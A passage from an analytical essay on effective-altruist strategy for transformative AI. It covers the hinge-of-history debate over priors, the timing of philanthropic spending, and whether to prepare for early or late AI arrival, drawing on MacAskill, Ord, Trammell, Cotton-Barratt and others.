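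Mogensen and Kiely are right that the argument can't show that the risk of extinction is low. A calculation that starts from a trillion trillion future people assumes survival, so it can't be used to estimate how likely survival is. But many people who believe we live in a time of perils also expect humanity to survive it. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction this century and expects safety afterwards gives a 90% chance to a future in which today's people were among the most influential of an astronomical number. MacAskill objects to that belief, and the short futures that raise Mogensen's prior don't make it more plausible.

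### Should early people expect more influence?

Ord's reply does apply to long futures. He agreed with MacAskill that no available evidence could overcome a prior of one in a million, but thought the prior was wrong. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once. If either happens early, it can't happen later, so the probability that it happens in a given century should fall the further ahead one looks.

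Ord uses Laplace's rule, the 1/(*n* + 2) formula we applied to the arrival of AI in the previous section. He supposes that *Homo sapiens* has gone about 2,000 centuries without a decisive event, so the chance of one in the coming century is about 1 in 2,000. A variant he prefers halves this. But he would rather measure history in lives than in years, because far more people are alive now than in most earlier centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so the coming century counts for about a twentieth of history so far. That raises the prior to about 5%, or 2.5% on his preferred variant.

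MacAskill answered that Ord had given a prior for a different claim. "A lock-in will happen this century" is not the same as "I am among the most influential people ever", since a lock-in might happen without anyone being able to affect it. He also gave several reasons not to use Laplace's rule for the second claim:

- The first person ever to live would have to give a 50% chance to being the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow.
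- The answer depends on when the count begins, which could be with the first mammals, the first humans or the first computers.
- The probabilities don't add up. If exactly three people ever live, the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential, for a total of 3/4, although one of them must be.

Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for something like strength, or where the total population is known. He would use it where one occurrence rules out any others, as with extinction. He also argued that if a century that ends in extinction or lock-in has a decent chance of being the most influential, MacAskill's prior implies almost no chance of either in the next hundred years. Ord found it suspicious that anyone could learn this just by counting possible future people.

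Ord admitted that his own prior has an awkward consequence too. When time is measured in centuries, it gives only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the decisive event would not have happened by now. Another commenter applied both priors to the Moon landing. A uniform prior makes it very surprising that humans reached the Moon so early in their possible history, while Ord's makes it surprising that they took so long.

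Neither man persuaded the other, and in the published version MacAskill called Ord's proposal a red herring. He accepted that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but treated this as evidence to add to the prior, not as part of it. The table applies the same evidence to each prior to show how much the result depends on which one you start with, although the priors are for slightly different claims.

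| Prior | After evidence as strong as a good trial (Bayes factor 3) | After "decisive" evidence (Bayes factor 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million trillion (MacAskill, a trillion trillion people) | 3 in a million trillion | 1 in 10,000 trillion |
| 1 in 100 million (MacAskill, a hundred trillion people) | 3 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill's 2019 post) | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
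| 1 in 40 (Ord's preferred variant) | 7% | 72% |
| 1 in 20 (Ord, Laplace's rule) | 14% | 84% |

Ord's approach makes more sense for a one-off event such as extinction, because it uses the fact that an early occurrence prevents a later one. His 5% figure is much less well supported than this general point, since it depends on treating all of human history as a series of equal trials, although nobody in the Stone Age could have destroyed humanity or locked in its values.

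### Being early is the strange part

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks that anyone who expects humanity to have a vast future has already accepted nearly all of the improbability that MacAskill points to, because everyone alive today would be extremely early in that future. He estimates that roughly a tenth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so living in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people.

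Shlegeris also thinks it quite plausible that early times are influential, partly because a small civilisation on one planet is easier to destroy. He concludes that people who find the coincidence too great should doubt that they are early. The future may be short, or they may live in a computer simulation that a later civilisation is running to study its past. MacAskill thought it strange to put almost all the weight on those explanations when there were others, for example that people today know too little to use their position well.

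He had himself argued in 2019 that simulations count against the hinge hypothesis, because later civilisations would most want to simulate the decisive period. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that this should hardly change what anyone does. Simulated people have little effect on the rest of history, so a decision's value still comes mainly from the case in which the people making it are real.

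MacAskill's 2019 post starts from a prior of one in 100 million that this is the most influential century and ends with a probability between 0.1% and 1%, though he called these figures very unstable. He told Gregory Lewis that most of the increase came from the facts that people live early in history, on a single planet, and at a time of very fast growth. Getting from one in 100 million to 0.1% takes a Bayes factor of about 100,000. Lewis asked why informal considerations like these could supply so large a factor while informal arguments about AI could not supply another factor of 100.

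Someone who starts from MacAskill's own 0.1% needs evidence that multiplies the odds by only about 110 to reach 10%, and someone who starts from his 1% needs a factor of 11. Those are still large factors, but ordinary evidence can supply them. Lewis also worried about using such priors to settle questions of fact. Before anyone had modelled the climate after a nuclear war, the same reasoning could have "shown" that nuclear winter was almost certainly no threat to human survival, since such a threat would have made that period too important.

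### How heavy is the burden of proof?

A forecast that AI will soon transform the world needs much less evidence than the hinge hypothesis. In a 2021 post on the burden of proof, Karnofsky accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but denied that transformative AI in the next few decades is as extraordinary as it sounds. In an email quoted in *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he described Davidson's semi-informative priors as mainly an answer to people who think there is "a giant burden of proof". He considered specific arguments for a date after 2100 "reasonably close to nonexistent".

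Raising Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036 to an even chance would have taken a Bayes factor of about 12, while MacAskill asked for 10 million to support the claim that we live at the most influential time in history. The two claims are easy to confuse because Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account combines them. But AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did and still be only one of several such changes before civilisation settles into a lasting form. Preparing for transformative AI would then be urgent, even though its arrival would not make the present the most influential time.

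The burden of proof is also lower when the question is whether to spend now or save. Nobody can reliably send money a million years ahead, so the present only has to be more influential than the times that savings could reach. MacAskill grants this and considers a version of the hypothesis limited to the next thousand years. He finds it more plausible but still unlikely, because the facts that make the present unusual will probably also hold for the next few centuries.

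In *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, Ben Snodin estimates a prior for the limited version of the claim. If the best time to spend money is some 20-year period within the next thousand years, the prior probability that we live in it is 1 in 50. Snodin thinks this is low enough to justify scepticism but not low enough to outweigh the evidence, and that even without any evidence it would justify spending at least some money now. The figure assumes there is only one good period to spend in, which may well be too strict.

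### MacAskill's change of view

By 2025 MacAskill had moved to Forethought to work on preparing for advanced AI. In an interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and of an intelligence explosion soon after. He was especially concerned about a century's worth of technological progress arriving in a decade, because governments and other institutions wouldn't speed up to match.

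He attributed the change to a loss of confidence in one way of forecasting. His earlier argument took the outside view, which starts from how rarely any period is special and expects broad trends to continue. The inside view starts from how a particular process works. In early 2020, for instance, anyone who took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change, although such changes had been very rare in living memory.

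MacAskill had been informally comparing the two approaches since he first made his argument. He thought the inside view, as some people he knew practised it, had consistently done better. They had been right about the pandemic, the date of a vaccine, the growth of solar power, and the progress of AI as developers used more computing power. Some had also bet their own money on their forecasts and earned far more than the market average.

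The evidence about AI itself had also improved. Models were doing fairly well on tests of machine learning research, the ability that matters most if AI is to speed up its own development. Researchers had documented rapid growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms. MacAskill also argued that the next five to ten years would be special whatever one's prior, because spending on AI was rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. That rise can happen only once, and progress should be unusually fast while it lasts.

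He said that superforecasters did not share many of these views and tend to reason in the way he had given up. He also regretted not keeping a formal score. Informal scores are easily biased because people remember dramatic forecasts that came true better than ones that failed. On AI, though, Todd's scores favour him over the superforecasters.

These changes address much of the original argument. MacAskill objected that the case for a decisive period wasn't based on data or extrapolated trends, but much of the case for early AI now is. He also said that people have no record of reasoning reliably about such things. A few years of good forecasts make it less likely that those who expect a decisive period are mistaken, which weakens the charge of fishiness.

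The good forecasts don't change the prior. Suppose they cut the chance of a false alarm from 1 in 100, MacAskill's figure in 2019, to 1 in 1,000. The Bayes factor would then rise to 1,000, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100 million to only 1 in 100,000, but would raise Ord's prior of 1 in 40 to 96%. MacAskill didn't say in the interview which prior he would now use, or how likely he thought it was that the present is the most influential time in history.

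A good record of predicting solar power and AI benchmarks a few years ahead is also weak evidence about whether anyone's values will last for billions of years. Fast progress in AI doesn't refute his other main argument, that later generations will know more and so do more good with the same resources. Someone who agreed with everything he said in 2025 could still think that a dollar for AI safety would do more good in 2030 than in 2027.

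## Could money and effort do more good if kept for later?

MacAskill bases his case for patience on the fact that a donor who delays a gift can invest the money and give more later, whereas a researcher who delays a project gains nothing from the delay. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of the economy grows sevenfold over that time. Civilisation might last for billions of years, so donors who care mainly about the distant future lose almost none of it by waiting two centuries.

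MacAskill concludes that these donors should invest their money unless the present is unusually influential. He judges how influential a time is only by what direct spending could achieve then, which depends on what people know as well as on what is at stake. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the entire human future but had no way of knowing it. That moment was pivotal but not influential, because nobody could have deliberately used resources well.

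He suggests that donors think of future people, including their own later selves, as machines for turning resources into good outcomes. Suppose a donor's best option today is worth 1 unit. If a later person is equally likely to have a best option worth 2 units or half a unit, the average is 1.25 and the donor should pass the money on. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the average is 0.65 and the donor should spend it now.

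### Trammell's model

The economist Philip Trammell turned this choice into a model. As MacAskill describes it, the good done in a given year depends on how much money people spend, how quickly extra spending achieves less, and how good that year's opportunities are. The quality of the opportunities is what MacAskill calls influentialness. A discount rate then reduces the value of later years. In simplified form, the total is

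Σ (1 − *δ*)ᵗ × *hₜ* × *u*(*xₜ*)

where *xₜ* is the amount spent in year *t*, *u* is a curve that flattens as spending rises, *hₜ* is influentialness, and *δ* is the yearly discount rate.

Economists often use *δ* to represent impatience. Here it can represent the chance that extinction or lock-in will leave later donors with nothing to influence, so even someone who cares equally about every generation needs to include it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that the risk of human extinction is an indispensable part of the discount rate, whereas people can at least partly hedge against their own deaths by having children. Similarly, donors can name successors to act after their own deaths, but not after human extinction.

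In ordinary times, *δ* is small. Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk this century is less than 0.2% a year if spread evenly, well below a 5% return. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, concludes that under standard assumptions patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. If less patient donors fund the same cause, patient donors often do best to save everything at first, because the others already fund the present and leave too little for the future.

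### How a timeline changes the sum

Suppose transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. This chance is called the hazard. For a median of 12 years, like Ord's, the hazard *h* has to satisfy

(1 − *h*)¹² = 1/2

which gives *h* ≈ 5.6%. Suppose also that money is useless for preparation once AI arrives. A dollar saved for a year then grows to $1.05 but has only a 94.4% chance of still being useful:

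1.05 × 0.944 ≈ 0.991

The hazard slightly exceeds the return, so saving loses just under 1% of the dollar's expected value each year. Over 200 years, this produces an expected loss of about five sixths instead of a 17,000-fold gain. The two rates are equal when the median timeline is about 14 years, so with these assumptions a donor whose median is later than 2041 should still lean towards saving.

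A loss of 1% a year is small, though. A donor who waits three years loses 3% of the expected value, while someone who delays a one-year project by three years on the broad curve loses 14% of its value. The donor loses less because money grows in the meantime, whereas a researcher can't save working hours for later.

Diminishing returns matter more, because they are a reason to spread spending over many years. Suppose each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good, and influentialness stays constant. The best plan is then to spend, each year, a share of the remaining fund equal to that year's hazard, whatever the rate of return. With a median of 12 years, a donor would spend 5.6% a year, or about 17% of the present fund by the end of 2029. With a hazard of 0.2% a year, the donor would spend only 0.2% a year. Even a 12-year median therefore makes a patient donor spend almost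 30 times as fast, though most of the money still stays invested for now.

### If the early years pass without AI

A constant hazard is convenient but unrealistic for anyone with a broad timeline. If transformative AI hasn't arrived after 20 years, it probably faces obstacles that people didn't foresee, so its chance of arriving in the next year should fall. The table shows this decline for the broad curve.

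| If AI has not arrived by the end of | Chance that it arrives in the next year | Expected value of a dollar saved for that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1% | $1.04 |
| 2029 | 6.1% | $0.99 |
| 2032 | 6.5% | $0.98 |
| 2036 | 6.2% | $0.99 |
| 2046 | 5.0% | $1.00 |
| 2056 | 4.2% | $1.01 |

The 1% for 2027 is an artefact of the curve, which has to start at zero, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest the real chance is higher. After 2027, saving at 5% loses a little in expectation until the late 2040s, then becomes worthwhile again. A donor should therefore revise the plan as the years pass.

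Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, gives a simple rule for spreading donations over time. He wants to give the same amount every year until AI arrives, because early gifts have time to compound and later ones benefit from better information. If he knew AI would arrive in five years, he would give 20% of his fund each year; if ten, 10%. If both dates are equally likely, he applies each plan to half the fund, giving 15% a year for five years and then, if AI still hasn't arrived, 5% a year for another five. With a median of seven years, he would give about 20% in the first year and less in each later year.

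The first year's share is the average of 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of years until AI arrives, so early dates count heavily. With a median of 12 years, the share is about 15% on the broad curve but only 9% on the narrow one. A donor who becomes less certain of the date should therefore give more now, even if the best guess stays the same. But Dickens assumes that equal yearly gifts are best without deriving this from a model of what the money achieves. He also leaves out investment returns, which he says would matter little at 5%.

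Other models give a wide range of answers. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) concluded that donors together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time, they were spending at most 3%. In an earlier model by Dickens, described in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with a short timeline. The choice may matter less than this range suggests, since in most of Cook and Corlouer's cases the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest.

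### Will the money be worth more when AI arrives?

The calculations so far use an ordinary investment return and a hard deadline. In Forethought's 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson question both. They argue that donors who take transformative AI seriously should expect their investments to grow perhaps 10-fold to 100-fold, because market prices don't seem to reflect it. They would have donors save most of their money to spend during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. By then, AI workers could replace the skilled staff who are hard to hire today, and donors who adapt faster than large institutions might find extraordinary bargains.

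AI-linked investments pay most if AI arrives early, which is also when a hard deadline would make the money useless. Much therefore depends on how useful money is after arrival. Let *k* be the good that a dollar does then, as a share of what it does now, and suppose a donor holds AI shares for three years. On the broad curve, there is a 10% chance that AI arrives in that time, and suppose the shares are then worth ten times as much. If they otherwise keep their value, each dollar is worth on average

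0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 × *k* = 0.9 + *k*

and waiting is better if *k* is more than 0.1. If the shares instead lose half their value whenever AI fails to arrive, *k* has to be more than 0.55. An AI takeover would make *k* zero, so a donor who expects takeover in half of the early cases needs money to be twice as useful in the rest.

Dickens is sceptical of very high returns. When a commenter on his post suggested expecting 50% to 100% a year, based on the record of funds that bet on AI, Dickens replied that shares that do especially well for three to five years have tended to trail the market afterwards, and that today's prices already reflect past gains, which all investors can see. A crash is also possible. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and one respondent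 thought the chance was at least 10%. Another wondered whether this would matter much, since money might be worth far less if AI had stalled. But if AI stalled for only a few years, donors would lose most of their funds just as they gained time to use them. Anyone whose wealth is mostly in AI companies can reduce this risk by selling some shares or giving some away now.

An August reply to MacAskill, Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, makes a stronger objection. Most donors who expect AI soon already hold AI shares, so their funds will grow together. Suppose a donor could give a billion dollars this year, half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for a tenfold return, the other money waiting to come in, which Manifund puts at $100 billion a year, will have grown tenfold too. The donor's $10 billion will then be 1% of a trillion-dollar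 total.

This largely removes the advantage of high returns. If each doubling of *total* spending adds the same amount of good, a tenfold rise in everyone's funds makes each dollar do a tenth as much good. In the example above, *k* falls to 0.1, the level at which waiting gains nothing even without a crash. The situation is also the reverse of the one in Trammell's model, where impatient donors leave the future short of money. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* roughly estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors have $400 billion in philanthropic assets and could plausibly spend 10% of it a year, so money may well be scarcer now than later.

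MacAskill could answer that AI workers will make money spent later so productive that *k* stays high even when there is far more of it. The dispute therefore depends on how fast a donor can scale up good projects. Manifund, a platform for funding charities, argues that organisations need calendar time to work out what to do, earn trust and learn from their mistakes, and that grants made now give them that time. Manifund has an interest in early giving, and suggests $100 million for its own programme. But according to Forethought's summary, MacAskill also worries that if philanthropy can expand only as fast as people learn from real-world experience, one step after another, more AI labour won't speed it up and his whole argument might fail.

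The table compares the pace of spending under the various approaches.

| Approach | Share of the present fund |
|---|---|
| Manifund's account of MacAskill's draft | About 5% by the end of 2029 |
| Spending equal to a constant hazard of 5.6% | About 17% by the end of 2029 |
| Dickens's rule on the broad curve | About 35% by the end of 2029 |
| Manifund's own recommendation | 30–50% by the end of 2029 |

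Someone with a median of 12 years can justify spending as little as 5% only if *k* is high. A high *k* depends on an untested claim about how well donors will use money in a period of upheaval, so a figure nearer the middle of the table seems wiser.

MacAskill himself wants donors to keep giving. In a passage that Manifund quotes, he says the best use of money now is often whatever will let people give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. Forethought's summary also describes the case for waiting as much weaker for small donors, perhaps because they can fund the best project available today without reaching diminishing returns.

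Saving also carries the risk that donors' values will change while they wait. MacAskill and Davidson discuss giving the money irrevocably to independent foundations whose constitutions limit what they may do. Many newly rich AI employees may wait without having considered any of this. Fortune (2026) expects most of them to use donor-advised funds, which give donors a tax deduction immediately but let them decide later where the money goes.

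### Will later people know better?

MacAskill's other reason for patience is that knowledge grows, which would hold even if money earned no interest. He argues that people's influence has increased over time, mainly because they have learned more and found better opportunities. Knowledge should keep growing, so the people who inherit today's resources should have even more influence.

MacAskill asks what a well-educated European in 1600 could have done for the distant future. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. Nobody knew about the main threats to humanity's survival, such as asteroids, or could have stopped them. Worse, the person would have believed that women and other races were inferior and that slavery was just. MacAskill thinks we should prefer that this European had passed their money on to us.

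The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is closer, but he thinks it gives the same result. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new lives, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. This reasoning would not lead people to save forever, because learning eventually slows and each generation that waits has less of the future left to influence.

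Mogensen finds it puzzling that we could have more influence than people in the past, since they helped to make everything that came later, including us. He answers that MacAskill counts only direct spending, so whatever earlier people achieved by shaping later generations' abilities and goals may count as investment instead. But MacAskill draws the line between the two in an odd place. Spending time to win more people over to impartial altruism counts as investing, while founding a religion that changes values for centuries seems to count as direct spending. Investing would more naturally be defined as using resources for a benefit in the distant future. By that definition, donors focused on the distant future are investing whatever they do, so they no longer have to decide whether to invest.

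Mogensen adds that a rising trend in what direct spending achieves doesn't show that saving is better. Donors have to compare spending today with investing today, and the value of investing may have risen just as fast. This is a fair criticism of most of MacAskill's evidence, although his question about 1600 does compare spending with investing for one person. Even in that case, the money would have had to last through four centuries of war, inflation and dishonest trustees before reaching anyone wiser.

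The unclear line is a practical problem for AI safety. A grant that pays for a young researcher's first project produces some results now and also trains someone who may do better work in 2032. A donor can't use MacAskill's distinction to classify this grant, and it seems more useful to ask how much good the grant does overall.

Four centuries of moral progress are also weak evidence of how much people would learn by waiting a few years. To illustrate the value of knowledge, MacAskill compares someone who has a 60% chance of choosing the right way to spend money now with someone later who has an 80% chance. If nothing else changes, the later person should get the money. But if AI's arrival would make the money useless, the expected value of waiting is 80% multiplied by the chance that AI hasn't arrived. On the broad curve, this falls below 60% after a little less than six years. Waiting therefore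 does more good only if people learn that much before then, which is possible in a young field but much faster than in MacAskill's historical examples.

### Which work is best done early?

Some kinds of work are more valuable when done early, even though time and effort don't earn interest as money does. Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of labour compares them and gives two reasons to start early besides course setting and serial depth, which an earlier section described. Self-improvement, such as education or making an organisation run better, brings benefits for longer if it happens sooner. Growth means using labour to obtain more labour later. An hour spent early on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work, and a movement can grow by more than 10% a year until it has reached the people who are easiest to interest. That growth rate is well above a hazard of 5.6%, whereas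 a 5% financial return is below it.

Nearsightedness is mainly a problem for early research on specific problems, which may turn out to be the wrong ones or ones that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought such research might easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or on choosing a better direction might have ten times its later value. Nearsightedness matters much less for money, political influence and committed supporters, because people can redirect them as the danger becomes clearer.

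He therefore recommended focusing on direction, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and on specific research after that. This advice depended on the forecasts of the time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median forecast for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and the most prominent researchers among them gave 2050, so he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away.

That decade ended in 2024, so Ord's schedule now favours specific research. Nearsightedness is a much smaller problem when researchers can study powerful systems directly. For someone who expects AI within three years, training a new generation of researchers is mostly too slow, and the direct work has to happen now. Growth is still worthwhile on a broad timeline because AI arrives later in many cases. Ord also allowed for some specific research in the early years, partly because it shows whether a risk is credible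 and gives the subject enough academic standing to attract others.

### Leaving problems to future AI

Today, people who favour waiting often expect to leave problems to superintelligent AI rather than to MacAskill's wiser generations. They argue that if the AI is misaligned, it will take over and other preparations won't matter, and that if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems itself, so alignment is the only problem worth working on now. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept part of this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. For instance, if AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, extra manual searching today helps only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late in the intelligence explosion.

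But some problems will arrive before AI can help with them. A small group might seize a country using only moderately capable AI. A later superintelligence couldn't easily restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of AI takeover, since AI systems can take over more easily when they are helping people who already have power.

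AI may also be unable to speed up institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times faster, to illustrate MacAskill's worry about a century of progress in a decade. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a quite different and far riskier course. Treaties take years to negotiate and political terms last for years, so whoever holds office when such rapid progress begins may make most of the important decisions. International rules can also last a long time. The last major agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new space agreements by about 2027.

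Other preparation determines how soon people can use AI's help. Procurement and data privacy rules often prevent civil servants who handle sensitive work from using the best models. Changing those rules and training staff could make that help available months sooner, which would be valuable when change is so rapid. Developers can also decide in advance how an AI adviser should behave, for example whether it should flatter a politician or refuse to help with a grab for power. A government that plans to leave its problems to AI has especially good reason to do this work early.

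Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources from superintelligence to a 20% chance of getting everything. Either could sign such a deal today, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the promise would be very hard to make credible. AI might eventually help enforce it, but the two countries would have to agree before they knew which of them would benefit.

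## Should effort be aimed at early or at late arrival?

People who decide to act now still have to choose which arrival dates to prepare for. A researcher who expects transformative AI before 2030 might test the safeguards on current models, while one who expects it in the 2040s might do more good by training students. To compare such options, they can multiply the probability of each scenario by how much good the work would do in it. The forecaster in the first section gives a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2029 and a 40% chance between 2030 and 2040. She should therefore aim an extra hour of work at the earlier period only if the hour would do more than four times as much good there.

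Leverage matters as much as the forecast in this calculation, but far fewer people have tried to estimate it.

### Early arrival leaves less time for others to help

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gives a reason to expect today's work to have high leverage if AI comes early. Only people working today can prepare for AI that arrives soon, so each of them contributes a larger share of the total effort than they would for AI that arrives in 50 years, which many more people will have time to prepare for. He was answering Ord, who had recommended the year before that people spend the next decade mainly on growth and on choosing a better direction.

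Cotton-Barratt assumes that people are unsure how hard AI safety is by several orders of magnitude. Each doubling of the total work then adds about the same chance of success. One more unit of work adds a chance proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work that people will do before they need a solution. Let *S* stand for arrival within 20 years of 2015 and *L* for arrival in the 50 years after that. The value of work aimed at early arrival, relative to work aimed at late arrival, is

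(*pₛ*/*pₗ*) × (*nₛ*/*nₗ*) × (*rₗ*/*rₛ*)

where *p* is the probability of each scenario and *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median answers, early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and late arrival would attract ten times as much work in total:

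0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

This calculation ignores the possibility that work today attracts more work later. Cotton-Barratt's other model takes the opposite extreme and assumes that effort on each problem grows exponentially, so adding 1% now also adds 1% at every later date. An extra unit of work then does most for the problem that has received least so far. His colleagues' median guess was that late arrival had already received three times as much work as early arrival, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. By this measure, work aimed at late arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival.

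He thought the true answer was somewhere between the two results, but his colleagues' individual estimates varied widely. In the first calculation, combining the lowest answers to each question makes early-arrival work about an eighth as valuable as the alternative, and combining the highest makes it about 150 times as valuable. He was most confident that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity of one kind would beat a typical opportunity of the other.

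Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035. On the broad curve from earlier sections, which has a median of 2038, the chance of arrival by then is about 40%, against 54% for the following 50 years. The ratio of early to late probability has risen from 0.22 to about 0.74, which would favour early-arrival work in both calculations if nothing else had changed. But the amount of work has changed too. If early arrival has now received three times as much effort as late arrival, the growth model gives 0.74 ÷ 3, or about 0.25, which makes work aimed at late arrival about four times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt saw early arrival as the neglected case in 2015, but late arrival may now be more neglected.

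### How good would the future be without a takeover?

Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future that follows is good. MacAskill and Mia Taylor add this consideration in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note that compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

| Full automation by the end of | Who leads | Pace of progress afterwards | State of the world |
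|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Very fast, mostly through better software | Much like today, with no binding international agreement on transformative AI |
| 2035 | Probably an American company or government project, possibly China | Slower | Governments and businesses have had about a decade to get used to AI |
| 2045 | The United States or China, with about equal probability | Probably slower still | AI has long been part of the economy, and safety researchers have had 20 more years |

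The authors distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. People can lower the risk of takeover, or they can improve what happens if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a coup that relies on AI. The value of each depends on how well the other problem goes:

- takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover
- trajectory impact = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding a takeover

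To estimate the value of the future, they suppose that nearly all of it depends on reaching one of the best possible outcomes, which requires several conditions to hold. The table gives Taylor's probability for each condition and then MacAskill's. Each probability is conditional on there being no AI takeover and on the conditions above it holding.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
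| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Those people's values survive reflection and bargaining with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
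| All of these (the product) | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor, but both rate 2035 highest. They conclude that the future is worth 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it comes in 2045. The 90% seems to be an arithmetic error. The note gives the product of Taylor's estimates for 2045 as 0.14, but they multiply to 0.16. With that correction, her estimates make the future worth 75% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2045, rather than 93% more.

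Taylor's reasoning about the concentration of power explains why a middle date might be best. If AI research is automated by 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country. She puts the chance that a small group then seizes power there at 22%, because progress would be too fast for institutions to respond. For 2045, her American figures fall to 35% and 7%. But China's chance of a decisive advantage rises from 10% to 50%, and she thinks such an advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. So as the date gets later, the main danger shifts from an American coup to Chinese dominance, and the danger is smallest in between.

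But most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the two conditions about values, which are the hardest to estimate. If only the conditions about power and catastrophe are counted, the future is worth just 4–6% more with arrival in 2035 than in 2027. Taylor calls her numbers for values "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. Both had expected the latest dates to look best, and they say they could easily have ranked 2027 highest on a different day. They consider the numbers less important than the general point, which is a good one, that scenarios should be compared by how much the future would be worth as well as by how much the risk could be lowered.

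### Researchers and funders

By these estimates, someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could lower the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that one. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could do this. If automation comes by 2027, there will be little time to train anyone else, so people who already understand the problem will be scarce.

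They give funders the opposite advice, to aim closer to 2035. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully within a year or two, but with more time they could build organisations. Slower progress would also give donors longer to hire AI systems as safety researchers. Smaller gifts can be useful sooner. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd said that METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter, and he thought that well-targeted donations could still make a difference.

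The Forethought note also lists growth in people's own resources as an advantage of later dates. The effective altruism movement, to which many of these donors and researchers belong, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But as with donors' AI shares in the previous section, growth gives an organisation more leverage later only if the organisation grows faster than the field.

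MacAskill and Taylor tentatively advise people who work on improving the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover to focus on the scenario where transformative AI arrives in 2045. Such work is wasted if AI takes over, and they expect takeover to be less likely after two more decades of safety research. But it may not be less likely. Today's models learn from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to align, and a later kind of AI might lack that advantage. Safety researchers also have close ties to the companies now in the lead, and would probably have less influence if a government or Chinese project were leading instead.

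This advice covers only leverage, so readers still have to supply the probabilities. The broad curve gives a 15% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and a 40% chance in the following decade. If those periods stand for the 2027 and 2035 scenarios, a researcher would have to lower the risk by about 3.4 to 4 times as much in the early scenario to make it the better target. Greenblatt gives about a 50% chance of arrival before spring 2031, so for him 1.3 to 1.6 times as much would be enough, even if all the remaining probability fell in the 2030s. Two researchers with identical skills could therefore accept everything in the note and still aim at different dates because they assign different probabilities.

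### Does a more dangerous scenario offer more leverage?

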